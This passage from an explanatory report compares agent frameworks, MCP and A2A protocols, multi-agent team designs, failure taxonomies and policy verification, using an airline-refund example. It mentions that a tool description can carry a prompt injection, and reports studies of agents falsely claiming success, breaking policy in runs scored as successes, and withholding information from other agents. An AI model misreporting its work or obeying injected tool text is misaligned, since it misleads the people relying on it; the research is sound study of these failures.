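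Schemas leave a similar gap. If the payment company's tool expects cents and the agent passes 420, meaning dollars, the customer receives $4.20. The call still succeeds because the argument is a number, as the schema requires. The older agent languages required a shared vocabulary to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. MCP instead relies on whoever writes the tool's description to state the unit, and on the model to use it.

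The model reads the description as part of its input, so a dishonest writer can also put a prompt injection in it.

An agent card has the same limits. A bank's card might list "checks disputes against live records" as a skill, but the client can't confirm this from the card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that signatures on cards are optional, and that a signature can show who signed a card and that nobody has altered it since. A signed card can still contain a false claim, but the airline knows who is responsible for it.

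### A controlled comparison of MCP and A2A

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, built three versions of an application that answers questions about open-source software projects from four public data sources. In the MCP design, one agent called four tool servers and collected every result in a single context. In the A2A design, a coordinator sent subtasks in parallel to four specialist agents, each with its own context. A hybrid design sent simple questions to the MCP design and complex ones to the A2A design. Each design answered 30 questions five times, for 450 runs in total, all with the same Claude Sonnet model.

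| Questions | MCP, one agent | A2A, five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (one source, one project) | 8.9 s, 4,671 tokens, 1.7¢ | 19.8 s, 1,988 tokens, 1.6¢ |
| Medium (several sources, one project) | 30.3 s, 9,965 tokens, 4.4¢ | 36.0 s, 6,420 tokens, 5.2¢ |
| Complex (several sources and projects) | 51.8 s, 34,959 tokens, 13.0¢ | 45.1 s, 11,318 tokens, 7.9¢ |

On complex questions, the A2A design used about a third as many tokens as the single agent and cost 39% less. A single agent rereads its whole context at every step, so early results add to the cost of every later step. The time savings were less impressive. Dobrovolskyi reports an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.29, which means a randomly chosen A2A run would be faster than a randomly chosen single-agent run about 65% of the time. On medium questions, A2A used fewer tokens but cost more, because more of them were output tokens, which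 cost five times as much as input tokens.

These differences may not come from the protocols, because the experiment also changed the number of agents and contexts, and the A2A specialists called their data sources directly without MCP. A framework that ran the same four specialists as ordinary subagents, without A2A, would probably save a similar number of tokens. Separating the effects of the protocols from those of the number of agents would require testing one agent and several agents, both with and without each protocol. Dobrovolskyi also tested only one model, on a single machine, where messages between agents have almost no network delay.

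The MCP version took 706 lines of code, the A2A version 1,530 and the hybrid 1,899. Of the 824 extra lines in the A2A version, 291 set up web servers for the agents. A2A seems to add code within a single application, but it may still save work between companies, where each side would otherwise need to learn the other's interface.

Even this small project shows that protocols change after programs are built on them. Dobrovolskyi's agents published their cards in a file named agent.json, while specification.website's *A2A agent cards* tells developers to check for agent-card.json. A client that looks only for the second file would not find those agents.

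### Expertise not needed

Examples and documentation reduce what a beginner has to know. Wang and colleagues count more than 200 example notebooks for AutoGen and more than 500 examples for LangChain. It is harder to tell how much a developer can build with them before needing to understand the framework, but questions and bug reports give some indication.

Wang and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, along with 8,710 discussions among their developers. Each project had to have more than ten stars (a kind of bookmark) and some documentation. GPT-4 summarised every discussion in a sentence, and the researchers sorted the problems into types after reviewing 500 of the summaries by hand. The paper gives two sets of figures for the results:

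| Type of problem | Share in the introduction | Share in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Task termination | 25.6% | 21.63% |
| Redundant messages between agents | not given | 9.86% |
| Tools and outside services | 14% | 25.61% |
| Performance and memory | 25% | 16.03% |
| Versions and dependencies | over 23% | 23.53% |

The figures in the results section are probably more reliable, because they add up to about 97%. The introduction's figure for termination is almost the same as the later figure for tools, so someone may have mixed up the two. The paper also once puts versions at "over 25%". In either set of figures, termination and versions each account for at least a fifth of the problems.

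A termination problem is a run that doesn't stop when it should. In about 8% of cases, agents or tools kept calling one another until the framework's limit on repetitions stopped them. A framework can supply the limit, but the developer has to define when a customer's problem is solved, which takes some understanding of both the task and the framework.

Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, studied posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 64,098 issues (bug reports and requests) from 18 agent projects on GitHub. They describe their Stack Overflow data as 3,191 questions with accepted answers, but before the final filtering they had found only 530 accepted answers for 2,871 questions. The 3,191 must therefore include questions without accepted answers, and seems to count questions and answers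 together.

Installation and conflicts between software packages were the most common topic on Stack Overflow, at 21.9% of posts, but were among the easiest to resolve. Orchestration, at 12.5%, was among the hardest, along with retrieval, which means finding the right documents for a model to read. Questions on these two topics took longer to resolve and more often had no accepted answer. GitHub issues about orchestration also tended to stay open for a long time. In one example, agents built with Semantic Kernel announced function calls but never ran them, although the developer had configured the tools correctly.

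This suggests that frameworks reduce the expertise needed to start building an agent more than the expertise needed to finish one. A beginner can install a package and copy an example in an afternoon. But to prevent a double refund, they have to know how LangGraph resumes an interrupted node, which a developer who wrote the loop by hand wouldn't need to know.

The two studies differ on how common each problem is. Wang and colleagues attribute 23.53% of problems to versions. In Asgari and colleagues' GitHub data, regressions after updates make up 3.87% of issues and installation problems another 5.88%. Much of the gap may come from how each team defined its categories. The percentages are also based on the number of discussions, so a conflict that takes ten minutes to fix counts as much as a fault that takes a week.

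### Frameworks compared by ease and cost

Wang and colleagues ranked frameworks by how many of the 1,575 projects listed each one among their topics. LangChain led with 105, followed by LangGraph with 26, AutoGen with 22, CrewAI with 19 and LlamaIndex with 12. GitHub stars were a poor guide to use. MetaGPT had 59,200 stars but appeared in only two projects, while LangGraph had about a third as many stars and appeared in 26.

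The ten leading frameworks account for only 199 of these listings. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's other finding that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combine two or more frameworks. That quarter is about 394 of the 1,575 projects, and if 96% of them each listed at least two frameworks, there would be more than 750 listings. The researchers also checked the files that declare which packages a project uses, and they may have found many more frameworks there, or the 96% may refer to a smaller group.

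To assess ease of use, the researchers read another 11,910 discussions. LangChain and AutoGen did best for quick prototypes, with over 78% of developers naming them, and LangChain and CrewAI did best for beginners. LangChain and AutoGen were also the most complex to maintain. But 6,006 of the discussions were about LangChain and only 224 were about CrewAI, so popular frameworks were far more likely to attract both praise and complaints. The paper also calls CrewAI's documentation insufficient in one paragraph and excellent in the summary below it.

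LangGraph allows loops, but Wang and colleagues wrongly define it as a directed *acyclic* graph, in which no path can return to an earlier node. They do so even though they explain that LangGraph arose because LangChain handled loops badly. Anyone choosing a framework from their table might wrongly reject LangGraph for an agent that has to retry a step.

In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) compared the running costs of 22 frameworks, using the same model, GPT-5.2, and the same pair of agents, one to solve each problem and one to check the answer. The problems came from three standard tests, covering mixed reasoning, school science and school mathematics. Thirteen frameworks had almost the same average accuracy, between 74.6% and 75.9% (the number is given as twelve in the paper's text, but thirteen appear in its table). Most cost between 0.14 and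 0.18 cents per task and took four to six seconds.

The choice among ordinary frameworks hardly affects the bill at these prices, since the gap of 0.04 cents comes to $400 over a million tasks. Failures cost much more. Upsonic, a less widely used framework, cost $1,434 in one day because it kept repeating requests when it couldn't extract an answer and kept adding old material to its prompts. (The paper's figure of 4.78 million tokens for Upsonic is probably wrong, since that many tokens would have cost under $10 at the other frameworks' rate.) Camel ran for eleven days on one of the tests without finishing.

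AutoGen scored only 4.55% on the mathematics test, but it used up its request quota and stopped before the end. The thirteen similar frameworks all scored about 44%, which Rasheed and colleagues attribute to the model's weakness in multi-step calculation. This explanation is hard to believe, because the same paper reports that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Nearly identical scores across different frameworks suggest a fault in the shared set-up, perhaps in how it read the answers.

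### Effort saved and effort moved

A sceptic could accept that frameworks speed up the first version and still argue that they only move the work to debugging and upkeep. If a hypothetical framework saved 100 hours at the start but added ten hours a month afterwards, the team would be behind after ten months. The time it takes to build a prototype therefore can't settle whether frameworks reduce the total work.

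Frameworks have created extra upkeep for developers. AutoGen's architecture changed completely between versions 0.2 and 0.4, and existing programs were no longer compatible. LangChain's switch to a new version of Pydantic, a library for checking data, broke many builds. CrewAI requires exact versions of some libraries, so it often clashes with other frameworks in the same project. The airline's developers would have to deal with such problems even if their refunds worked the same way as before.

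However, handwritten code needs upkeep too. Model providers change their interfaces, and a team's own loop also needs a rule for when to stop. If the airline had written its own program without checkpoints, the power failure after the $780 refund could have lost the record of the cancellation as well. Discussion forums are one-sided, since developers report the bugs they meet but rarely post about code they didn't have to write. And if frameworks make agents easier to start, people will attempt more ambitious ones, which have more faults.

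Frameworks probably reduce total effort for prototypes and for agents that need pauses, recovery and many integrations. They are harder to justify for a small agent that has to run unchanged for years. The case for shared protocols is stronger, at least where many applications use the same tools, because every new connection adds to the work saved and each party maintains only its own side.

These judgements rest on indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues counted problems, Rasheed and colleagues measured accuracy, time and cost, and Dobrovolskyi counted lines of code. None of them timed developers or compared a team that used a framework with a similar team that didn't. A controlled trial could randomly assign developers to build the airline's agents with or without a framework, and record their hours until the agents passed the same tests. It would also need to bring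 them back six months later, after a few library updates, to find a planted fault and add a new rule, because the sceptics are worried about difficulties that arise after the first working version.

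## When several agents do better than one, and how they fail together

A framework makes it easy to divide a job among several agents, but the airline could give one agent all the tools and all three rules. The argument for using several agents has four premises, each true of only some tasks: the task divides into parts, an agent works better when its context contains only its own part, agents working at the same time finish sooner, and one agent can catch another's mistakes.

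### Anthropic and Cognition in 2025

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice one day apart. Yan (2025) wrote *Don't Build Multi-Agents* for Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described the research feature of its assistant, Claude.

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the task, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and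 failed.

Anthropic says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." Its post doesn't give the token budgets in the 90.2% comparison, so it's unclear how much a single agent with the same budget would have improved. Anthropic also warns that teams are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which it says is true of most programming.

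Yan's example is building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., while another builds a bird that doesn't move like the original. Showing both subagents the full task helps, but the bird and the background may still clash because neither subagent can see the other's decisions as they work. Yan concludes that agents should share full traces and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. He recommends defaulting to a single agent that works through the task in order. For very long tasks, a second model can compress the history, though he admits this is hard to get right.

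The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents read and report, so if two of them run the same search, they only waste tokens. Yan was mainly concerned with agents that write, whose work has to fit together. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) revised his position and now supports teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes, though he still considers loosely organised swarms "mostly a distraction." Cognition also has a manager agent that gives parts of large projects to child agents. This is hard to reconcile with the one-writer rule, since the child agents presumably write code too.

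### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and design. It covered four team designs and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which was about a year old in October 2026. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a manager, a decentralised team lets every agent message every other, and a hybrid team combines the two. All designs had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps.

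| Test | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and a manager combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams still divided the work, assigning one agent to look up a recipe that was available instantly and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The average change across all tests and team designs was −0.3%, which is a poor guide to any particular task.

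Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is at best a tendency. A single agent succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, and decentralised teams still did better. In financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in centralised teams. The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

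The airline's refund is closer to the Minecraft task, because its steps also have a fixed order, so three agents would mostly wait for one another. A customer with problems with four unrelated bookings would be a better case for a team.

Many tasks have some parts that depend on one another and some that don't. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes LATTE, a system designed for such tasks. A lead agent draws up a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. Workers can claim any subtask whose dependencies are finished, and add subtasks they discover. The lead can reassign work that has stalled.

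The researchers compared LATTE with four other team designs on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library. They ran 300 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both less than a year old in October 2026. LATTE scored 80%, compared with 74% for decentralised teams and 70% for a leader with workers. The six-point lead over decentralised teams could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but the differences in token use and overwritten work were much clearer. Successful LATTE runs used an average of 148,000 tokens, compared with 419,000 for decentralised teams. Agents overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per trial, compared with 35.4.

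A version of LATTE that couldn't change its graph after planning scored only 58% overall. But on the library task, where the required functions were known from the start, it matched the full system at 40%. This suggests a fixed graph is enough for a process as predictable as the airline's refund. The experiment shows how to run a team better, but because it had no single-agent condition, it doesn't show whether the tasks needed a team.

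### Separate contexts

Models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, a problem Yan calls context rot. A refund agent that receives only a booking number and the refund rules has less to distract it than an agent that has also read an hour of conversation about seats and luggage.

The objection is that somebody has to decide what to leave out. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Yan reports a similar problem with Cognition's manager agents, which act as if their child agents had information they were never given.

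This is less serious when a developer can list in advance what the receiving agent needs. The airline's refund agent needs the booking and cancellation numbers and can look up the rest. But suppose the customer told the triage agent she would cancel only if the money went back to her card, not into a voucher. If the handoff leaves out that condition, the refund agent has no reason to ask about it.

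### Time and tokens

Anthropic reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. That figure combines the effects of running several subagents at once and letting each call several tools at once. A single agent can also call several tools at once.

Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use, which the developer pays for, kept rising as teams grew.

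In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and token use. Their test system, BenchAgent, ran a single agent and six team designs on ten sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming and following instructions. Each design attempted the same 3,302 problems three times. All seven used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, which was 18 months old in October 2026.

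| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent. It got about 101 more problems right per run, 65 of them from one set of reasoning problems. EvoAgent also revises its agents' prompts, so better instructions may explain the gain just as well as extra agents. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and scored lower overall. It followed instructions far better than the single agent (85% against 63%) but did far worse on competition mathematics (4% against 49%).

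These problems need few tools, unlike the airline's work. Fu and colleagues also ran GAIA, 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis beat the single agent on GAIA, 46.67% to 37.58%, and used fewer tokens, while EvoAgent fell slightly behind. When they switched the model to Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. Each GAIA result comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but the ranking depends on both the task and the model.

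Teams don't always use more tokens than a single agent, as Dobrovolskyi's comparison of protocols also found.

### One agent as another's checker

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and a second agent that checks its work misses one mistake in ten. Only 0.5% of cases then end in an undetected mistake. But if both agents run on the same model, they may misunderstand the same things. For example, both might take "partially used" to mean that a booking can still be cancelled. If half of the mistakes come from such shared misunderstandings and the checker misses all of those, but still catches nine in ten of the rest, undetected mistakes rise to 2.75% of cases (2.5% from shared misunderstandings and 0.25% from other mistakes), more than five times the original rate.

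Yan thinks this worry is exaggerated. Cognition has one agent review another's code, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without the first agent's context, because it then has to work out the code's purpose. Yan argues that two agents with the same model don't share biases the way a person reviewing their own code would. However, Cognition sells this product, and its figures count only the bugs the reviewer found. Estimating the shared errors would require planting known bugs and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the first agent with reviewers that use a different one.

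A checker can also spoil correct work. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run. The team changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to right ones. Most of the first answers were probably right, so the team had more chances to spoil an answer than to correct one. In at least one case the agents had the right answer, but the system lost it before the final output.

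*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found real evidence.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a manager who could check the work. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the traces, rather than counts of wrong answers. The task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

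The airline can check a rule as exact as "the refund must match the reservation record" without a second model. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the two numbers, and they won't repeat the first model's misinterpretations.

### Three classes of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six human experts labelled what went wrong, and the study identified 14 types of failure in three classes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each class.

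**Specification issues (41.77%)** include agents that disregard their task or role, repeat steps or lose track of the conversation. The airline's triage agent would be disregarding its role if it told a customer that her refund had been approved. Cemri and colleagues now call this class "system design issues", which makes it clearer that the developer may be at fault.

**Misalignment between agents (36.94%)** includes ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification, and withholding information. *LumiMAS* (2025) defines withholding information as failing to share critical data across agents. Suppose the cancellation agent learns that one of two passengers has already received a $280 refund but doesn't mention it in the handoff. The refund agent then pays $560 for both, although the airline owes only $280.

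**Verification failures (21.30%)** include stopping too early, not checking the result, and checking it incorrectly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes incorrect checking as validating an erroneous output. For example, an agent might close a case after confirming that the payment service returned a receipt, without noticing that the receipt is for $4.20 when the customer was owed $420.

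A single agent can also repeat steps, ignore its instructions or stop too early, so these shares don't measure how much failure comes from using several agents. Measuring that would require labelling single-agent runs on the same tasks. The evidence has since grown to 1,642 traces, but according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model assigned the labels. The larger dataset therefore depends on how accurately that model labels failures.

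The list of failures also changes when agents belong to different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents with a common orchestrator and workspace. Some of the failures they found, such as a conversation that restarts and loses its history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. New failures also appear. For example, an airline's agent may never discover that a bank's agent can check for disputed charges.

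Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't fix everything, since organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). This seems right for the missing $280. A better model might check for earlier refunds, but it can't use information that no agent or tool gives it.

### How errors add up over many steps

If every step of a run succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is

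*P* = *p*ⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is about 90% for ten steps (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) but only about 37% for a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). The airline's correct trace had seven steps, so its chance of success was 93%. A single agent could have skipped the two handoffs and the second lookup, and its four remaining steps would have a 96% chance. Dividing the work therefore makes success slightly less likely here, even if every agent is as reliable as before.

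This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose 1% of bookings have an unusual format that makes the model fail at every step, and the model makes no errors on the rest. Each step is still 99% reliable on average, but 99% of runs succeed, however long they are. Dependence between errors can also make long runs worse. If the context fills up with irrelevant material, the hundredth step may be less reliable than the first. And if the triage agent passes on the wrong booking number, the other agents can follow their instructions perfectly and still cancel the wrong flight.

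The calculation also leaves out the fact that agents often correct errors. For example, if a tool returns an error message for a misspelled booking number, the agent can try again. If agents or checkers repair 90% of errors, each step's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a hundred steps succeed about 90% of the time. But if the same checking also turns 1% of correct steps into errors, reliability falls to 98.91%, and a hundred steps succeed only 33% of the time, which is worse than with no checker.

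A correction also has to come in time. If an agent notices the wrong amount before it pays the refund, it can look up the reservation again. If it notices only after paying, the airline has to ask the customer to send the money back.

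## What counts as correct behaviour, and what tests can show

The airline can count its agents' mistakes only after it has decided what a mistake is. A specification is an exact statement of what an agent must, may or must not do. Verification means checking an agent, or one of its runs, against a specification. In symbols, the question is whether

*r* ⊨ φ

where *r* is the sequence of actions in a run, φ is a rule in a formal language, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define the task in essentially this way in a survey of 38 studies. They divide the work into three stages: turning what people want into φ (specification), finding out whether *r* satisfies it (verification), and stepping in when it doesn't (enforcement).

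Verification is easy to confuse with validation, which checks whether the specification itself is right. For example, a run that relies on yesterday's check passes verification under Rule 1 even if the customer has flown since, which is a fault in the rule. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses "specified policy" for a company's written rules, which may differ from what the company wants. Capability evaluation measures which tasks an agent can do, but an agent that can process a refund may still skip the check. Monitoring observes deployed agents as they handle customer requests that have no prepared correct answers.

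### Outcome, path and claim

A test can check the final outcome, the path the agent took, or the agent's claim to have finished. Suppose a customer asks to cancel RES123, and nobody has flown. The agent's run might go in any of these ways:

| What the agent does | Final database | Rule 1 | Report to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, cancels, refunds $420 | correct | kept | true |
| Cancels and refunds $420 without checking | correct | broken | true |
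| Checks and cancels, then reports a refund it never made | wrong | kept | false |
| Checks, cancels and refunds, then reports that the refund failed | correct | kept | false |

The run without the check is hard to detect. Checking whether anybody has flown only reads the database, so the final database is the same whether or not the agent checks. A test that compares the final database with the expected one will always pass this run.

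That run is a failure even though the customer got the refund she was owed, because the agent didn't know that nobody had flown. If one booking in 50 is partly used, an agent that never checks gets the right result 98% of the time and refunds a used ticket the other 2%. An outcome test will catch this agent if the tester includes a partly used booking among the tasks. But if the customer would have said yes, an outcome test can't catch an agent that skips asking her to confirm, whichever booking the tester chooses.

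*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes, depending on the model and the domain. These "corrupt successes" include runs in which the agent took a forbidden action, but also runs in which it misstated a policy, reported a wrong detail or left a question unanswered. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations.

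False claims of success are also common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight families of models. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent reported success in nearly half of the failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs. Across all domains, the share of failed runs reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a model trained to reason at length doesn't necessarily report its results more accurately.

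These figures may be somewhat too high. Advani labelled a failed run as a false success if its last message contained wording such as "successfully" and no admission of failure. So an agent that cancelled the wrong booking and truthfully reported the cancellation would probably be labelled a false success. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 runs.

### Contracts, policies and fairness

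A tool contract covers a single call, stating the conditions its inputs must meet and what its outputs then guarantee. For example, the contract for refund_reservation might require an amount in dollars no higher than the booking price, and guarantee that a receipt means the refund was issued exactly once.

A policy can cover a whole run. Rule 1 concerns the order of two calls, so a check on one call alone can't establish it. For a booking *b*, it reads:

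for every *i*, if *a*ᵢ = cancel(*b*), then there is a *j* < *i* where *a*ⱼ = check(*b*) and the result is "none flown"

A program can test a rule about what must happen before a cancellation as soon as the agent proposes to cancel, because everything the test needs has already happened. A rule that every cancellation must lead to a refund is harder to test early, because the refund could still come at any time before the run ends.

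"Be fair to the customer" is hard to state this way. The airline could replace it with exact rules, such as charging the same fee for the same fare, but an agent could follow them all and still talk a confused customer out of a refund. Some unfairness is visible only when a reviewer compares many runs. Cao and colleagues, for example, mention agents that might demand extra verification from certain groups of users. They also accept that their method can't cover unwritten expert norms. They had a language model judge the agents' tone, and it gave all three perfect scores. The agents may all have been polite every time, but these scores can't help anyone choose between them.

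### Translating a written policy

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and translating them into formulas by hand takes time and expertise. A language model can do the translation instead, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls autoformalization.

The translations can look right but have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and planning problems aren't company policies, so a current model may do much better on refund rules. *PolicyKG* (2026) cites accuracies of 75% to 85% for earlier systems that extract rules from policy and legal texts.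 Even at 85% accuracy, about three rules in a 20-rule policy would be extracted incorrectly, and an agent could pass a check against one of those rules while breaking the actual policy.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three ways a translation can fail: the model can omit a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or misrepresent a condition. It recommends checking that at least one formal rule represents each written requirement. This check would catch an omitted clause but not necessarily a misrepresented condition.

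Software can find some other mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Some of its candidate rules blocked the tool needed to satisfy them. For example, the rule "call no booking tool until check_no_flown returns true" can never be satisfied if check_no_flown is itself a booking tool. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. Replaying rules over old runs also exposed a development version that refused 95.9% of the calls from successful runs.

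*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) instead limits the model to filling in a small template, and a program with fixed rules builds the policy from it. The policy then has the right format, but the model can still put the wrong content into the template.

People still have to review the result, because a sentence can have several reasonable translations. The $500 limit in Rule 3 could apply to each refund or to the whole booking, and only someone with authority over the airline's refunds can decide which. That person will probably find it easier to say whether two $280 refunds on one booking should be allowed than to read the formulas. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) also calls human oversight essential when mistakes have serious consequences, since ambiguous language can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

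### A simulated customer, database and policy

Once the airline has its rules, it can test the agent on simulated cases. In τ-bench, each task gives instructions to the model that plays the customer. In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money. The instructions describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief." The agent can't see these instructions or the answer key. It has to learn what she wants from the conversation, look up her order with its tools and apply the written policy.

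Yao and colleagues then calculate the score for the run:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

Here *r* is the score, and each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, which for Mei Davis is two sums of money, 54.04 and 41.64. This works only if each task has a single correct ending, so the researchers ran the tasks repeatedly and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every one with a low success rate.

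τ²-bench scores its airline and retail tasks on the same two things, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). It also adds a telecom domain where the customer has tools too, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. Advani found that only 3% of failed telecom runs ended in a false claim of success. This may be because the simulated customer could check the result, but it could also be due to other differences between the domains.

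### Succeeding every time

An airline receives the same kinds of request thousands of times, so it needs an agent that succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. This differs from pass@*k*, a common measure in programming tests, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, it succeeds in all *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ. With a 90% success rate, it succeeds in all of eight attempts about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430).

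In practice, testers don't know *p*. If they run a task *n* times and *c* attempts succeed, they can estimate pass^*k* as

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The estimate is the share of those groups that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 20%. This is lower than 43%, but a task with a true success rate of 90% will sometimes succeed ten times out of ten, which gives an estimate of 100%. Over many such tests, the estimates average 43%.

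In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on the same task eight times in a row, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.019), so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. An airline whose agents showed a similar pattern could give them only the requests they handle reliably.

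Cao and colleagues tested three models from 2025 four times on each task, and also calculated how often all four attempts succeeded without any violation:

| Model and domain | Success rate | All four succeed | All four succeed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 28% | 6% |
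| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 18% | 2% |

Mistral-Large-3 succeeds more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail, but the order reverses for single attempts when violations count as failures (16% against 27%).

Dantas and colleagues recommend a similar measure for single attempts, the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes both correctly and within the rules. In one τ-bench study they cite, software blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. That study used two small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. They give this finding and six of the other eight main claims they examine the lowest certainty rating, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different numbers. Their selection of studies is also incomplete. When they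 repeated their search in September 2026, they found only 13 of their original 38 studies, and ten earlier papers they had missed.

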